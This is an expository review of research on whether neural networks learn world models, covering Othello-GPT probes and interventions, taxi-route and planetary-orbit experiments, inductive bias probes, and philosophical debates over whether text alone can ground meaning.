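Researchers who intervene on a network assume that the edited activations resemble ones the network could produce by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common methods often violate this assumption. Suppose the natural activations for some category all lie within a circle of radius 1, and two of them are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre.

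This is harmless if the later layers ignore the difference. Grant and colleagues call it "pernicious" if the unnatural activations trigger a hidden pathway that the network doesn't normally use. The output may then change as the researcher predicted, but for the wrong reason. As a partial remedy, they add a penalty that keeps edited activations closer to natural ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that there is usually nothing to check such methods against, because nobody knows which successful interventions in a real network worked for the right reason.

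The Othello edits could have this problem. Nanda and colleagues found that the predictions changed only when they edited enough layers, and editing many layers at once may create a state that never occurs in normal play. Still, a hidden pathway would have to produce the right legal moves for thousands of different edited boards, which would require applying the rules of Othello to each one. It would be a strange coincidence if the model never used that pathway in normal play.

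Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, raise a deeper problem with a common type of experiment. Researchers translate a network's activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm, change one variable and translate back. If the outputs change as the algorithm predicts, they conclude that the network implements the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently complicated translation can match any network to any algorithm.

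This also happened in practice, in a test where a language model has to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. With a nonlinear translation, the edits had the predicted effect 100% of the time in language models with random parameters. These models had learned nothing, so the success came from the translation, much as it can come from an overly powerful probe.

Allowing only linear translations avoids this, which is a further reason to value the mine-and-theirs result. But a linear method would miss anything a network encodes nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports such encoding in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, although it reports no known example of a nonlinear representation affecting the output of a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated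 a translation to allow.

### A board made from local rules

In 2024, researchers traced individual neurons in Othello-GPT to find out how the network works out the board, and found many narrow rules. One neuron, for example, responds when someone has just played A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It then pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often right, because the opponent has just moved and may have trapped those discs, but it is wrong if B4 or C4 is actually "mine". Later layers then correct the mistake. The network applies this rule only to those squares.

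The researchers found similar rules for choosing moves. Of the 1,036 arrangements of discs that can make a move legal, neurons in three of the layers detected about 75% almost perfectly. Their best guess was that the network uses many independent heuristics, though they couldn't rule out that it also uses a single compact algorithm. Deleting one of these neurons usually had little effect. In the middle layers, it lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only about 1.5% on average.

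Part of this may be unavoidable because Othello-GPT has only eight layers for games of up to 60 moves. It has to make many checks at once, while a person can replay the game one move at a time. As with addition, a general rule could look like separate heuristics when researchers examine one neuron at a time. It is still unclear whether the local rules in this network follow from a shorter general one.

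A representation can also be real no matter how the network computes it, just as someone who works out a chess position by rules of thumb still knows where the pieces are. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a network that first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. The interventions test the second step, so they would give the same results whether the first step used one simple rule or many crude ones.

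The heuristics do weaken the claim that the network has learned the rule for trapping discs. That rule is the same everywhere on the board, but the network seems to have learned it piece by piece. Freeborn credits Othello-GPT with an internal model of both the board and the rules. The evidence for the board model is much stronger, while the evidence about the rules fits his description of "fractured" understanding. Whether the network uses its board model when it learns a new task is a separate question.

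### Other models and other rules

The main result has held up well. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that the linear probe worked even on an Othello model with a single layer. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen, and report that all seven learned the layout of the board, with similar features. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), linear probes could read the board from a model trained on chess transcripts, and edits made with those probes worked. Chess has more kinds of piece than Othello, and the transcripts weren't artificially generated, so the result doesn't depend on Othello's simplicity or on random games.

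In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on a mix of ordinary Othello and a variant, such as one that removes trapped discs instead of changing their colour. Probes trained on one game could be used to edit the network's representation of the board in the other game almost as well as probes trained on that other game. The networks had therefore learned a common format for the boards of both games, even though the same moves could lead to different boards.

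Another variant kept the rules but scrambled the tokens, so that the token for C4 in one game might mean F7 in the other. The probes for the two games initially had a similarity of only 0.03, where 1 means identical. Applying a single rotation to line up one set with the other raised the similarity to 0.98. Rotation also makes random probes more similar, but only up to 0.68.

Chawla and colleagues then gave a network moves from the ordinary game, rotated its activations partway through, and checked its predictions against the scrambled game. The predictions were nearly perfect when they rotated the activations at any layer except the last, and worse than random guessing without the rotation. This is good evidence that the internal board depends on the structure of the game and not on the particular symbols.

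Language models trained on ordinary text are harder to test this way, because there is no board to compare their activations with. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, argue that probes and interventions have already shown that such models represent the hierarchical structure of sentences, and so go beyond shallow heuristics. They reject the inference that a model trained on strings of words can represent only strings. Othello-GPT supports them on that point, since it was trained only on strings of moves.

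But each claim about a language model needs to be checked separately. Garg also compared several well-known probes with programs given only the wording of the input, and some claims held up. Probes trained to tell true from false statements about which number is larger were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish–English translation, while programs given only the wording did no better than chance. The evidence was weaker for probes that predicted a user's age, gender, education or socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations. They were 94–98% accurate, but a program given only the words of the conversation was 92–98% accurate. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal those attributes, so the probes' accuracy doesn't show whether the chatbot represents them.

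## Models trained on taxi routes and planetary orbits

Othello-GPT learned to represent the board from lists of moves. A model trained on lists of directions might learn a street map in the same way, which would let people map a city without surveying it. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on taxi routes in Manhattan.

Using records of where taxi rides began and ended, the researchers generated routes on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave the start, the destination and the compass direction of every step. They trained one transformer on shortest routes, another on "noisy" shortest routes, and a third on random walks. For the noisy routes, they randomly altered the street lengths to imitate traffic.

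All three models did very well by the usual measures. Given a start and destination that were not paired in training, they produced a valid route at least 96% of the time, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. Almost every next turn they predicted was legal. A linear probe could also recover the taxi's current intersection from the last layer with at least 91% accuracy.

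### Why legal turns are weak evidence

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model that is always right about which steps can come next must also be right about every longer sequence, but one that is nearly always right about the next step may have learned almost nothing. Their example is a simplified Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns until all the columns are full. The only illegal move is to play in a full column. Suppose each column holds 1,000 discs, and a program picks columns at random without tracking the board. If every combination of column heights is equally likely, the chance that no column is full is (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%, so the program will almost always make a legal move.

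The same problem arises with streets. Suppose a taxi can go north from either of two intersections, but can then turn east only if it started from one of them. Telling the intersections apart requires checking both steps, "north, east". A theorem about formal languages guarantees that for any two different states, some sequence of steps is possible from only one of them. That sequence may be long, so a test has to check several steps ahead.

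Vafa and colleagues designed two such tests. In the same-place test, two different routes lead to the same intersection, with the same destination still ahead. Any continuation that is legal after one route is legal after the other, so the model should accept the same continuations after both. The researchers counted a continuation as accepted if the model gave every step a probability above 1%. They sampled 30 continuations after one route, and the model failed if it rejected any of them after the other.

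In the different-place test, the routes lead to different states, so some continuations are legal after only one of them. The test measures precision, the share of the model's distinctions that are correct, and recall, the share of the real distinctions that the model makes.

| Training routes | Position read by probe | Same-place test | Different-place precision | Different-place recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
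| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Noisy shortest | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The same-place test is strict. Thirty continuations of 40 steps each contain 1,200 steps, so a model that rejected one step in 2,000 would fail about 45% of the time. The random-walk model's 50% score could therefore come from rare errors, and the model scored 100% when the continuations were one step long. The low different-place scores of the other two models are harder to explain by rare errors.

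### Impossible streets

To check whether the errors were just occasional slips, Vafa and colleagues drew the map that each model's routes implied. They generated routes for 6,400 random pairs of intersections and used a program to fit streets to the routes. The program used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route would otherwise have been impossible.

The map for the random-walk model contained streets that couldn't exist. Some were labelled northwest but led east, and others had to pass over neighbouring streets. For comparison, the researchers took correct routes and introduced random errors into 20% of them, to match the share of the model's routes that were invalid in this exercise. The resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so the model's errors were not random.

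The drawing is good evidence that the model's errors conflict with the real street plan, but weaker evidence that the model contains a different street plan. The program built the drawing from the model's routes, not from anything it found inside the model. Those routes needn't fit any single map, and the program couldn't fit all of them.

### What happens after a detour

A driver with a map can recover from a wrong turn. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the model could too by sometimes replacing its chosen step with a different, random legal step that still left the destination reachable. The table shows the share of valid routes.

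| Training routes | No detours | 1% of steps | 10% of steps | 50% of steps | 75% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 38 steps. With a 1% chance of a detour at each step, about a third of routes that long would include at least one. The share of valid routes fell by almost a third, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route invalid.

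Detours are a distribution shift for the two shortest-route models, because their training data contained no taxis that had strayed. But a model that had learned the map would need only the new position and the destination to continue. The random-walk model handled detours well even though it failed the same-place test half the time, so failing that test is a poor predictor of trouble with detours, at least for this model. The different-place scores match the detour results better.

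Varied training data also helped in Othello. Vafa and colleagues applied the same tests to the two networks from the original Othello study. The network trained on random games scored 98% on the same-place test, which here uses two openings that lead to the same board, and at least 99% on both different-place measures. The network trained on championship games scored 0% on the same-place test. When random legal moves replaced 10% of each network's choices, the network trained on random games still produced legal games 97% of the time, while the one trained on championship games did so only 5% of the time.

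The researchers also gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to determine the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it treated them alike in only 21% of tests. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this is weak evidence about current models.

### Testing a model by teaching it something new

Scientists use what they know about how a system works to draw conclusions from small amounts of new data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) built a test on this idea and called it an inductive bias probe. They fine-tune a model on small datasets and look at its answers to new cases, rather than reading its activations as other probes do.

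The reasoning starts from the "no free lunch" theorem, which is roughly that no learner does better than another on average if any rule could have produced the data. A learner can therefore succeed only by favouring some rules over others. A model that has learned how a system works should favour rules that depend on the state of that system.

One example is a walk along a line with five positions. The walker starts at position 1, and each token is a step right (R), a step left (L) or a pause. The sequences "R" and "R, R, L" both end at position 2, while "R, R" ends at position 3.

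The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the model on 100 labelled walks. They repeat this 100 times, each time with new labels and a fresh copy of the original model. A model that uses position to learn the labels should give "R" and "R, R, L" the same answer every time. It should often give "R" and "R, R" different answers. Two measures capture this:

R-IB = probability of the same answer, given the same state

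D-IB = 1 − probability of the same answer, given different states

R-IB stands for inductive bias towards respecting state, and D-IB for inductive bias towards distinguishing state. Suppose that four rounds of fine-tuning gave these answers:

| Round | "R" (position 2) | "R, R, L" (position 2) | "R, R" (position 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

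"R" and "R, R, L" get the same answer in three of the four rounds, so R-IB is 0.75. The answers in round 3 fit a proxy, the direction of the last step. "R" and "R, R" get the same answer in rounds 2 and 3, so D-IB is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Even a perfect learner would average a D-IB of 0.5, because two positions with random labels have the same label half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both measures are necessary, because a model that always answered 1 would have a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of 0.

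They trained several kinds of network to predict the next step on the line. On a line with five positions, every network's top prediction was always legal, but the transformer scored only 0.48 for R-IB and 0.68 for D-IB. An LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Scores were higher on shorter lines.

Positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same next steps, but the walker can take two steps left from position 3 and only one from position 2. A network that never predicts an illegal step must therefore distinguish such positions somehow, so these results don't mean that the transformer had lost the information about the walker's position. The low scores show that it made only partial use of this information when it learned the new labels.

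### Othello boards as a basis for learning

Interventions had shown that Othello-GPT uses its internal board to predict legal moves. The inductive bias probe tests whether such a network also relies on the board when it learns a new task. Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on Othello, and every one chose legal moves more than 99% of the time. They then fine-tuned the networks on small tasks that involved predicting labels randomly assigned to boards. For comparison, they gave the same tasks to networks with no Othello training.

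| Network | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, trained | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

Training on Othello made four of the five networks more consistent about identical boards, but not the transformer. All five became worse at telling different boards apart.

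Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal next moves, because two different boards can allow the same moves. The transformer's D-IB score was 0.458 for different boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for boards with different legal moves. All the other networks also scored lower on boards with the same legal moves. The researchers then fine-tuned models to reconstruct the whole board. The reconstructions often contained mistakes but still allowed the same legal moves as the real board.

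Similarity between boards could explain part of the gap. Boards with the same legal moves probably look more alike than other pairs, and a learner might reasonably guess that similar boards have similar labels. That guess lowers D-IB even though it uses the board. The comparison doesn't separate the two explanations. The R-IB result is harder to explain away, because two move orders that lead to the same board should always get the same answer.

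The trained transformer does better in another set of results from the same paper. The researchers taught the networks three less arbitrary tasks, such as saying whether black or white has more discs on the board. The transformer trained on Othello got this right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one, and it also did better on the other two tasks. Yet the untrained transformer has the better score on the inductive bias probe, calculated as R-IB divided by (1 − D-IB), with 4.5 to the trained transformer's 1.9. The researchers report that networks with better scores also did better on these tasks, but they give the correlations without a plus or minus sign, and their figures for the trained networks don't support the claim. Of the five trained networks, the RNN has the best score, 3.1, and the lowest accuracy on all three tasks. Evidently, a network can score poorly on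 the probe and still have learned something useful about the board from its training.

### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

The best-known experiment in the 2025 paper concerns planets. Kepler's ellipses predicted the planets' positions very accurately but didn't explain them, whereas Newton derived the ellipses from a law of force:

*F* = *G* · *m*₁ · *m*₂ / *r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Newton's law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses don't cover. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network trained to predict positions would learn Newton's law.

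A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict planets' next positions from ten million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets. The training sequences totalled 20 billion tokens. The model's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true positions. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 1/6,000 of the error from repeating the last position.

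The inductive bias probe gave a very different result. In Newton's mechanics, the relevant state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers fine-tuned the network on 100 small datasets, each based on a simple function of that state. The fine-tuned network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the force itself. For the eight planets of our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems. To see what law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five samples of the predictions and got five different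 formulas. Three of them were:

*F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · *m*₁))

*F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁)

*F* ∝ cos(cos(*e*^*m*₂))

None of the five resembles Newton's law, and three of them leave out distance altogether.

All five samples came from the predictions of a single fine-tuned model, and a program searching for a short formula to fit inaccurate numbers may well find a different one each time. The five formulas should therefore not be taken as five laws stored in the network. Vafa and colleagues say only that the network extrapolates "as if" it had a different law for each sample. When they ran the same procedure on a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, the procedure recovered Newton's law all five times, so the problem was in the network's predictions rather than in the search for formulas.

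The researchers ran a smaller version of the experiment on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from 2025. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 times and the strength of the force at 10 of those times, without telling it that the 10 values were forces. Each model then estimated the values at the other times, and most of its estimates were poor. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training text, so the difficulty was in recognising where it applied.

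### Kepler or Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the result comes from the network's design rather than a general weakness of transformers. One problem was that the 2025 experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. As in the modular addition experiments, the network had to learn from the data which tokens stood for neighbouring values. After training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from the network's token representations with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A network that represents positions this poorly will struggle to calculate distances, and therefore forces.

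The trouble was that there were too many bins, not that they were too coarse. In small experiments with waves, Liu and colleagues found that the error in the learned map followed a simple pattern:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15

*V* is the number of bins and *D* is the number of training tokens. By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. But using fewer bins makes the positions less precise, so an intermediate number works best.

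The alternative to bins is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, which Vafa and colleagues found worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to small errors that build up as the network predicts from its own earlier predictions. They added random noise to the positions during training so the network learned to handle imperfect input. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins.

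Even then, what the network learned depended on how many past positions it could use, so it did not consistently learn Newton's approach. Liu and colleagues trained linear probes to read the force on the planet from the network's activations, as well as the size, shape and direction of the planet's elliptical orbit.

| Past positions available | R² for forces | R² for ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
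| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

With 100 positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler might have done. With only two, it seems to calculate a force and use it to find the next position, as Newton might have done.

A little arithmetic explains why two positions favour forces. If positions are measured from the star, the next one is approximately

next = 2 · current − previous − *GM* · Δ*t*² · current / *r*³,

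where *M* is the star's mass and Δ*t* is the time between positions. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last is the effect of gravity. Suppose *GM* is 1, Δ*t* is 0.2, and the planet has moved from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). A straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it 0.04 towards the star, to (0.980, 0.199), which is where a circular orbit would put it. A network limited to two positions needs the gravity term to predict accurately, so it isn't surprising that a probe can find the force.

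The shortcut also depends on Liu and colleagues using the same value of *GM* for every orbit, whereas the stars in the 2025 experiment had different masses. Two positions are enough to estimate how fast a planet is moving but not how strongly its star pulls on it, so if the mass varies, the network needs at least one more position. The two-position network therefore solved an easier problem, and the experiment did not test whether it had learned how force depends on mass.

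The reply also relies on a different kind of evidence. The original criticism was about what a network does when it has to learn a new task, but Liu and colleagues used linear probes to show that their networks contain information about forces. They did not fine-tune the two-position network on small datasets to see whether it extrapolates according to Newton's law. Their paper does establish that the 2025 result came from one particular design, and that modest changes to that design can strongly affect what a network represents.

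The long-context network also predicted positions more accurately. An ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a step-by-step calculation. For a single planet and a fixed star, the ellipse is also exactly right, so the network had learned a real regularity and its training did not require it to learn another. Newton's law would have an advantage where orbits are no longer ellipses, such as when two heavy planets pull on each other. Liu and colleagues expect a network that calculates forces to generalise better to such cases, but they present this as speculation.

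### Did fine-tuning erase the physics?

In another reply, *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the test is at fault because fine-tuning changes the representations it is supposed to examine. They repeated the orbit experiment with a 109-million-parameter transformer and compared two ways of getting forces out of it: using a linear probe on the unchanged network, and fine-tuning the whole network, as in the 2025 paper.

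They tested the probe and the fine-tuned network on 50 sets of orbits with conditions outside the training range. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned network's. A linear probe given only the raw positions reached 0.45, so the network's own computation accounted for much of the first probe's accuracy. After fine-tuning, the neurons that had changed most carried less information about the planet's speed and its distance from the star.

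Internò and colleagues also point out that the fine-tuning examples all had a star of the same mass, although the original training data covered many masses. Such narrow data may have led the network to discard information it would need for other stars, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage came from fine-tuning itself and how much from the choice of examples. This criticism applies to the test on our own solar system. Narrow data can't easily explain the five strange formulas, which came from fine-tuning on thousands of systems with different stars.

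Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was. In a simulation of exploding stars, the networks predicted the next state poorly, and linear probes for energy reached correlations of at most about 0.2. After full fine-tuning, the correlation rose to 0.71 because the network had learned to predict energy during the fine-tuning.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. If a probe can read the force from a network but fine-tuning overwrites it, the network contains the information but doesn't build on it when it learns. The 0.91 correlation and the failed extrapolation can therefore both hold. The probe result matters more to someone who wants to extract physics from a trained network, and the failed extrapolation matters more to someone who plans to fine-tune the network on a new problem. Even with the high correlation, the formula that Internò and colleagues obtained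 from their probe isn't Newton's law. It contains 1/*r*², but adds it to another term instead of multiplying it by the two masses.

A more recent experiment casts some doubt on how general the 0.91 result is. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained transformers of about the same size on only 100,000 simulated orbits. They used linear probes to try to read the planet's acceleration from four unchanged networks. The errors were 98.7% to 99.4% as large as those from guessing zero acceleration every time, so accurate information about forces doesn't automatically appear in a network that learns to predict orbits. This doesn't directly contradict the 2025 result, because all four networks used positions relative to the star and had far less training data than the 2025 network.

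Christou and colleagues also repeated the fine-tuning test, with 25 known forces for each orbit. They scored each prediction by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true directions, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. The plain network averaged 0.337. A network that used relative positions, and had extra training on how its representation of a planet should change over time, averaged 0.544. This supports the view that design matters, although both scores are low and come from a single training run. On one elongated orbit, predicting the same direction every time scored 0.39, slightly better than the networks tested there.

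Some of the networks had to predict a physical quantity as well as the next position during their original training. When that quantity was angular momentum, which stays constant throughout an orbit, the average squared error in long forecasts fell from 0.86 to 0.14, and it fell in all five training runs. Predicting forces brought no clear benefit. The average error over three runs was higher than without force prediction, but errors varied too much between runs to show that predicting forces did harm.

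## Whether text alone can teach meaning

A network that had learned Newton's law would still only be computing with numbers, which people decided stand for planets. Some philosophers and linguists think language models are in the same position with words. They argue that a model could learn every pattern in English without knowing what any of it is about, because it has only encountered text. Others reply that the patterns are most of what meaning requires, or that a model can get its link to the world from the people who wrote the text.

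### The Chinese room and the dictionary

*Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) traces the sceptical case back to a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. In it, someone who can't read Chinese is in a room with a rule book that specifies which characters to send out in response to those that come in. By following the rules, the person gives fluent answers to questions in Chinese without understanding any of them. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols by their form isn't enough for meaning.

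Block's argument concerned one way of producing answers, a lookup table. Searle's is broader, because his rule book could contain any program. If he is right, a program that tracks an Othello board understands no more than one that looks up its answers. A well-known reply is that the person is only part of the system, and the room as a whole might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rule book, leave the room and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply think someone who runs a program in their head needn't share whatever understanding the program has.

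In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad recast the worry as the symbol grounding problem. He described someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more symbols. The words in a book have meaning only for the people who read it. As *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) explains, Harnad held that some of a system's symbols must be meaningful to the system itself, through its relation to the world.

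Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that the two arguments differ in scope. Searle's applies to neural networks as well as to programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Harnad had only rule-based programs in mind, and he thought the problem was solvable. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes his solution. A system first learns to tell things apart and identify them from sensory input, which gives meaning to a basic set of symbols. It can then combine these to build the rest. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the words "striped horse".

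On Harnad's account, most words don't need a direct connection to the world, as long as some have one. A model trained only on text seems to have none. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies the symbol grounding problem to text in general, arguing that words are symbols too and are just as ungrounded.

### The octopus

The best-known version of the argument for language models comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language:

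*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*

Here *E* is the set of expressions, *I* is the set of communicative intents, and *M* is the set of pairs (*e*, *i*) where someone can use *e* to convey *i*. For example, *e* might be "Open the window!" and *i* the speaker's aim of getting someone to open a particular window. Understanding an expression means working out *i* from *e*.

Bender and Koller also recognise conventional meaning, the part of an expression's meaning that stays constant across all the contexts in which people use it. This too connects language to something outside language, because it must be possible to test a sentence for truth against a model of the world. Training text contains only the expressions, so Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on text cannot learn either relation.

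They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for B's thoughts, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that about similar messages. A finds the reply meaningful, but only because she assumes the sender meant something by it. Then a bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what sticks or bears are.

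This story combines a claim about meaning with a prediction about behaviour, and the prediction has held up less well. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the bear emergency, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's models give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller can't answer that these models' training text is full of such advice while the octopus had only two people's messages, because they insisted that the amount of text makes no difference. They reasoned that people keep thinking of new things to say, so an octopus without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This overlooks that the octopus might generalise from the replies it has seen. A better answer for them is that companies also fine-tune current models on human judgements and often train them on images, so these models haven't learned from form alone.

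The claim about meaning is harder to test. Bender and Koller discuss programs that learn to translate between two languages from separate text in each, with no examples of translations. They write that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They would then infer that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. This is consistent, but it means that success at translation could never count as evidence against their claim.

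They also cite research on children. Dutch children who choose to watch German television don't learn German from it, and infants learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from a person but not from a recording. Language models learn differently from children and are trained on far more language, so these findings are weak evidence about what a model could learn.

In another thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but without any inputs or outputs. Someone then asks the model to run a program. They agree that this is unfair because the training data leave out what the model would need, and say that this is their point. They also consider the objection that real code includes unit tests, short pieces of code that check whether other code works and often state what a program should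 output for a given input. They accept that a learner could get some of the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. By their definition, such a learner has partial grounding as well as form.

### A theorem about learning from assertions

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked how much a learner could get from unit tests in principle. A programmer who writes "assert x == 3" expects x to equal 3, so code contains many clues about which expressions have the same value. Merrill and colleagues imagine an ideal learner that can request any such clue:

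*A*(*e*, *e*′ | *c*) = 1 if *e* and *e*′ have the same value in context *c*, otherwise 0

After a finite number of these questions, the learner must produce a representation of each expression. A second procedure, which can't ask questions, must then use the representations to tell whether two expressions have the same value in any given context. Merrill and colleagues call this emulating the language's meaning. They leave aside whether the learner really understands. They note that if meaning consists in picking out real objects, an ungrounded system lacks it in a direct sense, and the open question is whether the system could behave as if it understood meaning.

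They prove that emulation is possible when an expression has the same value wherever it can occur, as "2 + 6" does in arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one with the same value as the expression. For both "2 + 2" and "1 + 3", it might stop at "4". It then represents the expression by that string's position in the order, so two expressions get the same number exactly when they have the same value.

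Variables and pronouns don't meet this condition, because "x" and "it" stand for different things in different places. Merrill and colleagues prove that emulation can be impossible for such languages. In their example, each program contains a function that checks whether *n* < *M*. The value of *n* is written in each program and can differ between programs. *M* is the same in all of them, but it is not given to the learner and may be infinite. The learner has to represent the function well enough to determine when its result is the same as "True".

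Suppose the learner asks about *n* = 5, 100 and 1,000, and the result is "True" each time. *M* could be infinite, so that the result is always "True", or it could be 1,001, so that the result is "False" from *n* = 1,001 onwards. The learner receives the same answers in both cases, so it produces the same representation, which must be wrong in one of them. Asking more questions doesn't solve this, because *M* could still be either infinite or a finite number larger than any the learner has tried.

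The proof depends on requiring the learner to be right about every *n*, however large. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty largely disappears if *n* has an upper limit, because the learner can keep halving the range in which *M* might lie. For numbers up to a million, that takes about 20 questions.

I think a more basic problem with using the theorem against text is that it is mainly about the limits of learning from finite evidence. Someone who ran the programs would also see only finitely many results and couldn't rule out a larger *M*. In practice, one line of code stating the value of *M* would solve the problem, and that line is text. Merrill and colleagues say explicitly that they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect a similar result to hold for them.

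### Which premise to give up

The sceptical argument needs all of these premises:

- meaning is a relation to something outside language;
- a system can't mean anything unless it has its own connection to those things;
- training on text can't provide that connection.

According to van Duijn and colleagues, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) hold that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, known as its conceptual role. Piantadosi and Hill reject the idea that meaning has to be a relation to something outside language. Nobody has perceived justice, a prime number or a quark directly. What people know about them is mostly how they relate to other things, and text is full of such relations.

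There is some evidence that models can learn aspects of meaning from text alone. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2021 study of models trained only on text, in which the arrangement of colour words in the models' activations matched how people perceive colours. In a 2022 study, GPT-3 received a few examples of direction words such as "left" and "north" in a grid written out as text. It then used other direction words correctly, including when the researchers rotated the whole grid. It failed when they scrambled the directions so that the usual relations between them no longer held.

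The rotated grid also shows that relations alone establish that north is opposite south, but not which way north is. GPT-3 could adapt to a rotated world because a few examples settled which way all the directions pointed. The small arithmetic networks had the same limitation, because the same pattern of symbols could stand for addition or multiplication. A defender of conceptual roles can reply that English has so many interlocking relations that no other subject matter would fit them all, which is plausible but unproven. Bender and Koller would object that relations among words are just a deeper kind of syntax and leave out why people speak.

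Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) accept that words refer to things in the world, but deny that each speaker needs their own connection to those things. Most people who mention the mathematician Peano never met him. They refer to him because they belong to a community whose use of the name goes back to him. A model trained on that community's writing may inherit reference in much the same way.

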